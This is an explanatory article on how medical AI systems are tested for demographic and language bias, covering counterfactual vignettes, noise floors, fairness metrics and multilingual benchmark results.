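# Testing medical AI for bias across languages and data types

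## What bias means in medical AI, and why language and data type matter

Bias in medical AI is a systematic difference in how well a system works for one group of patients compared with another, or in how it treats them. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues define it as a difference in performance for or against a subpopulation on a given task, such as a difference in how well a system diagnoses disease in Black and white patients (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, 2021). Most tests for bias concern large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and write replies. Most of those tests use short cases in English.

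A typical test for bias describes a patient, such as a 62-year-old woman with pneumonia, in a vignette: a few lines of English giving her age, sex, race, symptoms and temperature. The tester changes "woman" to "man", or "Hispanic" to "white", and checks whether the model still advises admission.

Information about the same woman could reach a model in other forms. She might write to her clinic in Spanish that she has had *tos y calentura* (cough and fever) for three days and runs out of breath on the stairs. *Calentura* is an everyday word for fever in much of Latin America, while textbooks use *fiebre*. She gives no vital signs and does not mention her race. Her chest X-ray contains no words, so a tester cannot change "woman" to "man". Her blood results arrive as structured data, meaning values in fields instead of prose, such as a white cell count, a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL as a measure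 of kidney function, and a code for sex. A model could pass the vignette test perfectly and still misread her Spanish, miss shadows on women's lungs more often than on men's, or judge her creatinine against the wrong normal range.

Language can also work as a clue about where the patient is. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the same headache, blurred vision and nausea in six languages, 30 times each. The severity scores barely changed (7.7 to 8.0 out of 10), but the model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and in none in Japanese or Hindi. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the rate for non-English prompts by up to 76.7 percentage points, and placing the English-writing patient in Tokyo cut it from 30% to 6.7%. Japanese prompts translated back into English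 produced roughly the English rate, so poor translation does not explain the difference. The model apparently inferred a country from the language and adjusted its advice to fit. A test that only changed words within an English vignette would have missed this effect. However, the study covers one model and one set of symptoms, and a 30% rate represents only nine of 30 runs.

### How text and images reach a model

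Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, describe the usual way of building that vocabulary. The procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in the training text into a new piece. English dominates the training text, so English words end up as a few long pieces ("un", "relat", "ed"), while words in many other languages stay split into many short ones.

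Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens that the same 2,009 sentences need in different languages. Hindi needed 4.78 times as many as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, but only 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's newer one. Odia, a language of eastern India, still needed 5.01 times as many. More tokens mean higher cost, and less of a long medical record fits into the model's input. It is less clear whether they also mean worse answers. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that more tokens per word went with lower accuracy across 10 models and 16 African languages, but the association was statistically significant in only about half of the regressions. Languages that need more tokens per word also tend to have little training text, which may partly explain the lower accuracy.

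A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, turns images into tokens as well. Google's open medical model MedGemma, for example, resizes each image to 896 by 896 pixels and follows the design of Google's general-purpose Gemma 3, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). In that design, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it, an image encoder divides the picture into 4,096 small patches, averages neighbouring patches until 256 remain, and passes these through a layer that converts them to the format of the language model's word tokens. An X-ray and the question "Is there pneumonia?" then enter the language model as one sequence. A CT scan goes in slice by slice. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) caps a scan at 85 slices, or 21,760 tokens.

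The image and text parts of a medical AI model learn from different data. Google, for example, tuned MedGemma's image encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, nearly all of them patches of pathology slides, while the medical text came largely from exam questions. The two datasets also represent different patients. Unbiased answers to written cases are therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased on X-rays, and a good score on English questions about X-rays doesn't show how the model would do on questions in Spanish.

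### Matched cases

A counterfactual test changes one patient attribute in a case, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the model's answers. For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of vignettes from the records of a Boston emergency department. Each vignette listed the complaint, vital signs, history and medicines. The two vignettes in a pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name. The researchers invented the names because the records contain none. Five models assigned every vignette an urgency level from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent).

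The simplest result is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two versions get different levels. It ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. A flip rate should be compared with the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when the same prompt is run again. Young and Matthews measured the noise floor for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which changed 2 of 499 answers (0.4%).

Even a flip rate far above the noise floor does not show that a model favours one sex. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super flipped on 43.8% of pairs, but the shares of women and men it rated as urgent differed by only 0.7 percentage points because the flips went both ways and nearly cancelled. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on only 12.0% of pairs, but its flips put the woman at the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. Young and Matthews also ran a test in which they changed only the name, to another of the same sex and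 race. DeepSeek still flipped on 9.9% of those pairs, with no lean toward either sex. Much of the flipping therefore looks like sensitivity to any change of wording, which makes a lopsided direction better evidence of sex bias than a high flip rate.

The idea behind these tests requires more than swapping a word. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to an individual if it would be the same in a world where that person had belonged to a different demographic group. Everything that group membership causes would also change in that world. For example, creatinine depends partly on muscle mass, and 1.2 mg/dL is within many laboratories' normal range for men but above their range for women. A tester who changes "female" to "male" but keeps the same creatinine value has described a patient with different kidney function, so a changed answer may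 be correct.

### Error rates in real patient groups

With X-rays, testers usually compare errors across real patients whose true condition they know instead. The table below shows a hypothetical model that flags a disease in two groups of 1,000 people, each including 100 who are sick. The detection rates of 90% and 60% come from an example in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026); the other counts are invented.

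| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, and the model flags disease | 90 | 60 |
| Sick, and the model misses it | 10 | 40 |
| Healthy, but the model flags disease | 90 | 60 |
| Healthy, and the model clears them | 810 | 840 |
| **False negative rate** (missed ÷ all sick) | 10% | 40% |
| **False positive rate** (wrongly flagged ÷ all healthy) | 10% | 6.7% |
| **Accuracy** (correct ÷ everyone) | 90% | 90% |

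Accuracy is identical, and a sick person in group B is four times as likely to go home undiagnosed. A flag also means the same thing in both groups, since half of the flagged patients are sick in each. Statisticians call that property predictive parity. What fails is equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define for a yes-or-no prediction as

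P(flag | sick, group A) = P(flag | sick, group B).

Their stronger criterion, equalized odds, also requires that healthy people in each group be flagged at the same rate, so that false positive rates match. Demographic parity requires only that the model flag the same share of each group (here it flags 18% and 12%), regardless of who is sick. Calibration requires that a given risk score or urgency level correspond to the same real outcome rate in every group. DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to that in the triage test, despite its lopsided flips. Among patients it placed at the same level, women's and men's hospital admission rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Young and Matthews cite a proof by Chouldechova that when a disease is more common in one group than in another, these criteria cannot all hold at once except in degenerate cases.

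Studies of bias in medical AI often focus on underdiagnosis, which means calling a sick patient healthy or missing a disease. The terminology in imaging papers can confuse newcomers. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues train models to predict the label "no finding", so a sick patient whom the model calls healthy is a false *positive* for that label, although the mistake is the same as a missed case in the table. They take their correct answers from automatically labelled radiologists' reports, and they warn that those labels may already reflect doctors' own underdiagnosis. If doctors missed the disease too, the patient is counted in the "healthy" rows and the model's wrong answer is scored as correct.

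A summary score can also hide bias. Many imaging studies report AUC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones across all possible cut-offs, but a clinic uses only one cut-off. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) points out that at that cut-off a model may overdiagnose one group and underdiagnose another, and that the AUC for each group can mask this.

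A model can have unequal error rates across groups even if it treats similar patients the same way. Suppose it detects 95% of advanced disease and 60% of early disease in every group. If 80% of the sick people in one group have advanced disease and only 40% in another, it will detect 88% of cases in the first group and 74% in the second. The gap disappears when both groups are weighted to the same mix of stages. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when the populations differ, and recommend that testers state their causal assumptions and adjust for the patient mix. That seems right for explaining why a gap exists, but the explanation does not help the people whose disease the model missed.

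### Three gaps

A second language adds a second comparison, and it is easy to run the two together. Suppose a model answers the same medical questions about two patient groups in English and in another language, with these accuracies:

| | English | Other language | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Group 2 | 76% | 58% | 18 points |
| **Group gap** | 4 points | 12 points | **Difference in gaps: 8 points** |

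A group gap is the difference in accuracy, error rate or recommendation between two patient groups. A language gap is the difference in performance on the same medical content in two languages. The difference in gaps is how much the group gap changes when the language changes, here 12 − 4 = 8 points. Subtracting the language gaps, 18 − 10, gives the same result. The same calculation works for two data types, such as text and X-rays. Only the difference in gaps can indicate whether changing the language worsened the bias between groups, and estimating it takes far more cases than estimating either gap alone.

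The gap between groups can also be zero while patients come to harm. Suppose a model scores 80% for both men and women in English and 60% for both in another language. The gap is zero in each language, but patients who write in the second language get twice as many wrong answers. Those patients are also a group, often one that already has poor access to care. An audit that compared only men with women, or Black with white patients, would pass a model with this pattern in both languages.

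*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested for a language gap with matched questions on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. It concluded that safety shown in English, or in the strongest models, may not hold for the models that clinics with few resources can realistically run. The score of the one frontier model tested fell only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa, and the model gave no harmful answers in either language. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) found an overall language effect in every model it tested except OpenAI's o3. A language gap therefore depends on both the model and the language, and has to be measured for each combination.

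### A human baseline

Care without AI has language gaps too. Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, studied about 1.27 million message threads that patients of one Massachusetts health system sent to their primary care teams in 2021. Patients who preferred English got a reply within one business day on 68.4% of threads, compared with 58.0% for patients who preferred Spanish.

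That raw gap of 10.4 points shrank to 5.7 once the researchers adjusted for patient characteristics, postal code and the time of the message, and to 4.1 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.7) when they also compared patients within the same clinic. Much of the raw gap therefore reflects where and when people sought care, and the researchers suspect that the clinics serving more Spanish speakers had fewer staff or slower routines. Adjusting for message content left the remaining gap about the same. Patients with other preferred languages, or none on record, showed no adjusted gap (0.1 points, interval −0.8 to 1.0).

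The study covers one health system during the pandemic, and it sorted patients by the preferred language in their record, which may not be the language they wrote in. It also leaves out people who never wrote. Only 17% of the Spanish-preferring patients seen that year sent a message, compared with 44% of the English-preferring ones. The study measured the speed of replies, not their quality. Rotenstein and colleagues note that AI drafting could narrow such gaps by producing replies in other languages, or add new ones through poor translation. A clinic that adopted it might close the 4.1-point gap entirely while sending its Spanish-speaking patients worse advice, which reply times would not reveal.

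## What English text-only tests measure and find

Most English text-only tests are either counterfactual or adversarial. In an adversarial test, researchers write questions that are likely to draw out biased replies, and people grade the model's answers.

### One test item, step by step

In the United States, doctors give patients from racial and ethnic minorities less pain treatment than white patients. A model trained on American medical text could do the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) uses a counterfactual test to check for this disparity.

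One case the researchers used describes a 38-year-old with signs of a kidney stone: three hours of sudden pain in the left flank, vomiting, pacing, grimacing, a heart rate of 104 and blood in the urine. A line above the case introduces the patient, for example as "a 38-year-old Black woman". They wrote eight versions of that line, covering four races and two sexes, and kept every other word the same. In a second set of prompts, the line gave only a name and an age, with names such as Lakisha Washington and Greg Baker.

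The model had to reply in a fixed format, with a pain score from 0 to 10, one of four classes of painkiller (from none to a strong opioid) and a one-sentence reason. A program can score such replies without human judgement, but longer free-text answers might reveal a bias that doesn't show up in a pain score and a drug class.

The test gave the model each version five times because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. At every step, the model computes a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. A number called the seed fixes the sequence of random picks on systems that support it.

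To compare two patients, the researchers subtracted the white man's score from, for example, the Black woman's on the same case and seed. If she got 8, 8, 7, 8 and 8 over five runs and he got 8, 7, 7, 8 and 8, the average difference is +0.2 points. In the larger of their two studies, they averaged within each case before averaging across cases, because a test with six cases has only six independent pieces of evidence, however many times the model runs each one.

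Small choices in the text of a case can ruin such a test. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two of the four models repeated that number every time, and the others did so in 83% and 61% of replies. The pilot found almost no difference between patients, but the models were mostly copying the rating, so Young and Matthews removed it.

### The noise floor

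A flip rate means little without the noise floor. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured that floor for several kinds of decision. Their program, FairMedAgent, takes a model through the steps of an emergency visit: triage, ordering tests, reading results, deciding on admission, prescribing and writing up. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, changing nothing between runs.

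Claude Haiku 4.5 was run ten times on each of 96 combinations of case and decision, and its action differed in 8.7% of pairs of repeat runs (374 of 4,320). All the differences came from 21 of the combinations. The rate of disagreement was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled substance. The higher figure may partly reflect a vague question, since the prompt gave no criteria for caution. Across six models, the overall noise floor (the rate of disagreement between repeat runs) ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it.

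Suppose a tester changes "white" to "Black" in 1,000 cases, runs each version once, and sees the opioid decision change in 100 of them. If 8.7% of opioid decisions change when the same case is rerun unchanged, about 87 of those changes would be expected even if race had no effect. The other 13 are within the range of chance, since a count like this can easily land 17 above or below its average, so the result doesn't show that race swayed one decision in ten. The same 10% would be striking for intensive care, where only 2.2% of decisions change on an unchanged rerun, but for controlled-substance caution it would be well below the rerun rate.

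A rate near the floor doesn't show that the model is fair, either. Let *p* be the probability that the model offers an opioid to the white patient, and *q* the probability for the Black patient. Two single runs then disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The bracketed term is the average of the two patients' noise floors. Only the last term comes from race, and squaring makes it very small. With *p* = 95% and *q* = 85%, the noise floors are 9.5% and 25.5%, which average 17.5%. The expected rate of changed answers is 18.5%, so a ten-point bias against Black patients adds only one percentage point.

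The direction of the changes is more informative, as it was in the triage test. In 1,000 such pairs, the opioid would go only to the white patient in about 143 and only to the Black patient in about 43. McNemar's test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each changed pair were equally likely to go either way, which here is almost never. In the earlier example, a 55–45 split of the 100 changed decisions would occur by chance more than a third of the time, and a 70–30 split less than once in 10,000.

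Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, doesn't always stop its answers from varying between runs. It removed all disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but the answers of a model on a commercial service still differed in 2.3% of pairs. If the clinic's system samples at random, a test at temperature zero also uses different settings from those used with patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring the floor separately for each decision and for both versions of the patient, at the settings the clinic uses.

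Many published rates lack this baseline. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a prefix giving a patient's race and sex to 150 exam questions and found that six models changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers. They compared each answer with one baseline answer per question, so an unknown share of the 20.3% is noise. Some prefixes also made no sense. For example, "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" was added to a question about a study's statistics that involved no individual patient. The researchers call the exercise a stress test, not a clean measure of cause and effect.

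### Questions that people grade

A counterfactual test can only find bias that makes a model's answers differ between two versions of a case. If a question is built on a racist myth and the model accepts the myth, the answer may be equally bad whoever asks. Adversarial questions are meant to catch such failures. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known collection, EquityMedQA, which was built at Google and tried out on the company's medical model, Med-PaLM 2.

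EquityMedQA has 4,619 examples in seven datasets. One holds 182 open questions, many with a biased premise. Another has 300 questions about health disparities, mostly in the United States, and a third has 106 about tropical diseases. Two more build on answers that Med-PaLM 2 got wrong. People wrote the 150 questions in one, and a language model wrote the 3,558 in the other, which make up over three quarters of the collection. The last two contain 323 pairs of questions that differ in the person's identity or another detail such as location.

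Raters looked for six problems:

- information that is wrong for some groups
- answers that leave out some groups' experiences
- stereotyped language
- no mention of structural causes of inequality, such as poor access to care
- failure to challenge a biased question
- answers that could lead to some groups getting less care or information

Physicians, health equity specialists and consumers gave 17,099 ratings in all, using three scoring guides (rubrics). One is for rating a single answer, one is for judging which of two answers to the same question is more biased, and one is for comparing the answers to two questions that differ only in a detail such as race.

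The equity specialists found bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to EquityMedQA and in 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health questions. The difference shows that the adversarial questions succeed in eliciting bias. The 12.6% does not estimate how often patients would encounter bias, because the researchers chose the questions to provoke it and based many of them on the model's past mistakes.

The measured rate of bias also depends on who grades the answers. On EquityMedQA, physicians and equity specialists reported similar rates (14.1% and 12.6%). But on a mixed set of 240 adversarial and ordinary questions, physicians saw bias in 7.8% of answers, while equity specialists saw it in 22.0% of the same answers.

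### Studies that found bias

Early tests found racial bias. Omiye and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial models nine questions about debunked racial beliefs in medicine, five times each. Every model repeated some of those beliefs, though not on every run. Zack and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to invent typical patients. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 97% of the patients it described were Black and 81% were Black women. Both studies tested models that developers have long since replaced, and they now matter mainly because later tests built on them. Pfohl and colleagues, for instance, reused Omiye's nine questions.

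In a much larger study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues (2025) attached 31 social and demographic labels to 1,000 emergency cases and found systematic differences in urgency, imaging and referral for mental health care. To check repeatability, they ran 100 cases five times on nine models and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this check covers totals, not individual cases. A model could recommend a scan for 40% of patients every time and still choose different patients on each run. Stable totals do support conclusions about average differences between labels, which were Omar and colleagues' main findings.

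Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, reviewed 38 studies published up to January 2025 and called bias "pervasive". They applied the term to findings as different as treatment advice that varied with race and image generators that drew surgeons as white men. They summarized the findings in words and did not calculate an average effect. They cited four studies that found no significant bias and warned that researchers in several others may have reported positive results selectively. None of the 38 studies examined bias in a system already in use.

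A second systematic review, of 24 studies, also includes null results. In one, Ito and colleagues (2023) found that a patient's race made no significant difference to GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) notes, however, that this test had only 45 cases. Lee and colleagues inserted 12 combinations of sex and race into emergency records and asked seven models for an urgency level, where 1 is the most urgent. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated Native Hawaiian women as more urgent on average (2.38) than white men (3.05). When the same model reasoned step by step before answering, the overall difference between men and women was no longer significant, though differences by race remained. Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini showed no significant difference by sex or by race.

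Some of the largest gaps come from FairMedQA, which Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) first released as *AMQA*. They started with 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and dropped those that had no patient, needed an image, or had a right answer that could change with sex or race, which left 801 cases. They removed all demographic details from each case, then made six versions in which the patient was Black, white, female, male, low-income or high-income. Pairing each version with its neutral original gives 4,806 pairs. In the first release, GPT-4.1 was over 10 percentage points more accurate for the privileged groups, and the most biased of the five models had a gap of more than 28 points. A later version covers twelve models, with gaps of 3 to 19 points, according to Young and Matthews.

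These gaps depend heavily on how the dataset was made. In FairMedQA, the versions of a case differ by more than a word. One language model writes a description of the patient's background, a second works it into the case, and a third, GPT-4o mini, answers both versions. If its answers show no bias, the pipeline can revise the description up to twice. On an older dataset that only swaps the attribute, GPT-4o had a gap of 1.5 points between men and women and 4.2 between white and Black patients. On FairMedQA, its gaps were 14.1 and 18.7 points. Xiao and colleagues take this as proof that their test is more sensitive, but a process that favours descriptions that mislead a model would also be expected to produce larger gaps. FairMedQA shows that loaded background details can lower accuracy more for some groups than for others, but it does not show how the word "Black" affects a model's answers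 in an ordinary note.

### A large null result

By contrast, in their main study with the pain test described above, Young and Matthews found no differences between the white man and any other identity that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. They ran 17 models in 24 configurations, counting the same model with step-by-step reasoning on and off as two. They used their own six cases and 50 from Q-Pain, a set that a clinician wrote in 2021 and that had exposed differences by race and sex in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The models gave 58,080 replies, and 25 of the 1,386 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05 before correction.

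A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the patient's identity had no effect. With a threshold of 0.05, up to one in twenty comparisons where identity has no effect can appear significant. Across 1,386 comparisons, that could produce up to 69 false positives on average, so 25 significant results are not surprising. Young and Matthews give no such benchmark because their comparisons share the same reference answers and small samples allow only certain p-values. With six cases, for example, the lowest possible p-value is 0.031.

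Researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The simplest approach, the Bonferroni method, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the full number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests below 5%. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *k* with 0.05 × *k* / 1,386, so a lone finding in this study would have needed a p-value below 0.00004.

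Young and Matthews also applied Holm's method within small families of seven comparisons, one for each combination of model configuration, set of cases, type of cue and outcome. Six differences remained significant, and all six favoured Black patients, who got higher pain scores or more offers of opioids than the white man. The six fall in five of the 102 Q-Pain families, and chance alone could produce a false alarm in about that many, so they are weak evidence, although their shared direction is curious.

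Because a test can miss a real difference, the researchers calculated how large a difference their data could still allow. The results for pain scores are reassuring, with 237 of 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases within a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions are less conclusive. Differences in how often a model offered an opioid all fit only within a margin of 16 percentage points, and the researchers' own six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 points. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain also offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly be offered one more often. And since the reference answer in all 50 cases is a low-dose opioid, the test could not show whether models give some groups opioids they should not have.

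Other null results have similar limits. *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral* (2026) found that one small open model gave stable answers across demographic versions of exam questions, but the study could not detect differences smaller than about 5.7 points.

Young and Matthews suggest, without testing it, that the training that teaches models to follow instructions and behave well has removed the most direct form of this bias, at least for short cases with short answers. That seems plausible given the older results. Replies did differ greatly between models. For the same white man in the same cases, the share recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. One model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than in a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. A clinic's choice of software could therefore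 affect a patient's pain relief far more than race did in this test, and finding no bias in one configuration is little evidence that another is unbiased.

### Labels, names and other cues

A tester can signal race with a label such as "Black", with a name or through details of a person's life, and these methods can give different results. Developers train models to be careful around explicit mentions of race, so a label may trigger caution that a name does not. In the pain test, Black patients' scores were slightly higher than white patients' in 15 of 17 configurations with labels and in 12 of 17 with names. With both methods, the typical difference was two or three hundredths of a point, too small to matter to a patient.

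Names can complicate these tests because they also hint at age, class and region. In an earlier part of the pain study, Gemma 3 seemed to give every other group slightly higher pain scores than white men. The researchers had used two names for each group, and nearly all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. Gemma 3 gave him an average score of 7.67, while the other 15 names, including the second white man, Todd Walsh, averaged between 7.73 and 7.83. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the study might have reported a bias in favour of minorities. The gap is about a tenth of a point and the researchers did not test it formally, but it is a good reason to use several names for each group.

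Larger studies outside pain care support the same caution. Tonneau and colleagues (2026), cited by Young and Matthews, found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. The cue affected the size and even the direction of the apparent bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) varied only names in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Asking the model to rank people instead of rating them made about as much difference as the names did.

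Other details in a record may matter more than race. Jarrett and colleagues (2026) checked triage decisions against what later happened to patients. Models changed patients' priority in harmful ways when the record mentioned a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a single sentence of stigmatising language pushed models towards less aggressive treatment. If doctors write such sentences more often about some groups, a model could treat those groups worse and still pass a test that uses race labels. These tests also leave out another possible cue, the way patients themselves write.

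### What the tests cover

Two further datasets change less of the case than FairMedQA. *DiversityMedQA* alters gender and ethnicity in exam questions, filters out changes that would affect the right answer, and reports notable differences in performance. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changes only pronouns and compares GPT-4.1's explanations. The explanations were similar in meaning, averaging 0.82 on a scale where 1 is identical, though some cited different risk factors for the same diagnosis. The main results include no score for two runs with the same pronouns, so ordinary variation in wording may explain part of the difference.

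| Test | Language | Data type | Patient attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquityMedQA, by Pfohl and colleagues | English | Open health questions | Race, ethnicity, gender, income, disability, location and others |
| FairMedQA, by Xiao and colleagues | English | Exam cases in text | Race (Black, white), sex, income |
| *DiversityMedQA* | English | Exam questions in text | Gender, ethnicity |
| MEDEQUALQA, by Ghosh and colleagues | English | Medical questions in text | Pronouns (he, she, they) |
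| FairMedAgent, by Bellibatlu and colleagues | English | Invented emergency cases in text | Race and ethnicity, sex, age, insurance, limited English |
| Pain test, by Young and Matthews | English | Pain cases in text | Four races, two sexes |

The researchers mostly acknowledge the gaps in their tests. Ghosh and colleagues note that their test omits race, age and income, and they tried only one model. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave out non-binary gender, disability and religion, and their only comparison between patient groups so far is a four-case pilot, which is too small to show anything. Pfohl and colleagues say their method cannot establish whether a system would lead to fairer health outcomes once in use. Young and Matthews tested neither dialect nor insurance, gave each case a single age and used American racial categories. They propose testing in other languages next, and a few researchers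 have begun testing fairness across languages.

FairMedAgent comes closest to including language. It labels some patients as speaking limited English, but the label and the rest of the case are in English.

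## How answer quality changes with language

Measuring a language gap requires asking the same questions in both languages, but a clumsy translation can make a question harder or even change its answer. To address this, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had medical experts check every translated item in *HealMed*.

They took 1,000 English items from nine existing datasets and built versions in German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Each version began as a machine translation. GPT-5.5 produced the Thai translations, and the rest came from GlobMed, a multilingual dataset that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*. Two experts fluent in English and the other language then reviewed every item. The first scored and corrected the machine translation. The second scored it independently, checked the corrections and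 fixed any remaining errors. The reviewers were 23 physicians and other medical experts.

Of the 1,000 items, 300 are multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams. Another 300 give the model two statements, such as a line from a patient's history and a conclusion about that patient. The model decides how they relate, for example whether the first supports or contradicts the second. The other 400 are open questions that need a written answer, half of which members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine.

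### Small losses for some models, collapse for others

Chen and colleagues ran 14 models on the multiple-choice and two-statement items. They classed Thai, Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource languages and compared each model's average accuracy in those three with its average in the other six. The five proprietary models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in the lower-resource languages. They got 79% to 84% of the items in those languages right, while none of the other nine models got more than 60%.

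Among those nine, overall accuracy was a poor guide to the language gap. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Google's Gemma 3 27B had almost the same overall accuracy (65.0% and 65.3%), but Qwen2.5 had a gap of 26.8 points and Gemma 3 had one of 9.7. Medical training didn't eliminate the gap, which ranged from 13.6 to 20.8 points in the three medical models. Most of the open models are older than the proprietary ones, so age may explain part of the difference between the two groups, but it can't explain all of it. OpenAI's o4-mini came out two weeks before Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and is in the group with small losses, while Qwen3-32B lost 21.7 points even when it reasoned step by step.

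The average model scored 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, which is about the same as its loss in Japanese (6.1) and Chinese (6.5). It lost more in the other two lower-resource languages, 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. The losses in Zulu varied widely, and few models were close to the average. Across the six datasets, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 84% in English to 79% in Zulu, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 77% to 26%.

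Part of that collapse may come from failure to follow the answer format. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B got one of 75 questions from a Spanish medical exam right in Zulu. Random guessing among four or five options would average 15 to 19 correct answers. A score so far below chance suggests that the model mostly failed to give the single-letter answer the prompt required. The score may therefore understate the model's medical knowledge, but that knowledge wouldn't help someone who writes to it in Zulu.

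On the open questions, a model judge (GPT-5.5) rated each answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with a reference answer, agreement with medical consensus, clinical appropriateness, and safety. The overall score is the average of the five ratings. Eight of the ten models tested scored lower in the lower-resource languages than in the higher-resource ones, by as much as 1.38 points. The exceptions were GPT-5.4, which scored 4.35 in the lower-resource languages and 4.31 in the higher-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 3.93 in both.

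| Language | Average loss of accuracy against English (14 models) | Average drop in open-ended score (10 models) | Open-ended answers scoring below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1 to 6.5 points | 0.09 to 0.27 | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 points | 0.36 | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 points | 0.94 | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 points | 1.26 | 59.7% |

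Many of the poor answers had language problems. In Zulu, the judge found terminology problems in 64.2% of cases, major fluency problems in 52.7%, and answers in the wrong language or a confusing mix of languages in 30.9%. Low safety scores were less common, at 22.5%. Outright refusals were rare. Of the four proprietary models that Chen and colleagues checked, GPT-4o refused most often, and it declined only 2.0% of the Zulu questions.

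### What translation does to a score

A low score in Thai can mean that the model understands Thai badly or that the question was poorly translated. Some translation errors are obvious, such as "bachelor's degree" becoming "single man's degree", an example from the instructions to *HealMed*'s reviewers. A question can also be accurate but look odd to a Thai doctor because every word is in Thai. Thai doctors keep many technical terms in English because no authoritative Thai version exists, according to the Thai clinician on the project. When a long drug name is spelled in Thai letters, they may have to work out the English original.

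Chen and colleagues kept both the machine translations and the corrected versions, so they could run the same models on each. For a given dataset and language L, with A standing for accuracy, the comparison is

shift(L) = [A(reviewed, L) − A(machine, L)] − [A(reviewed, English) − A(machine, English)].

The English text is the same in both versions, so the second bracket measures only changes between runs. If a model scored 60% on the reviewed Thai questions, 54% on the machine-translated ones, and 81% and 80% on the two English runs, the shift would be (60 − 54) − (81 − 80) = 5 points.

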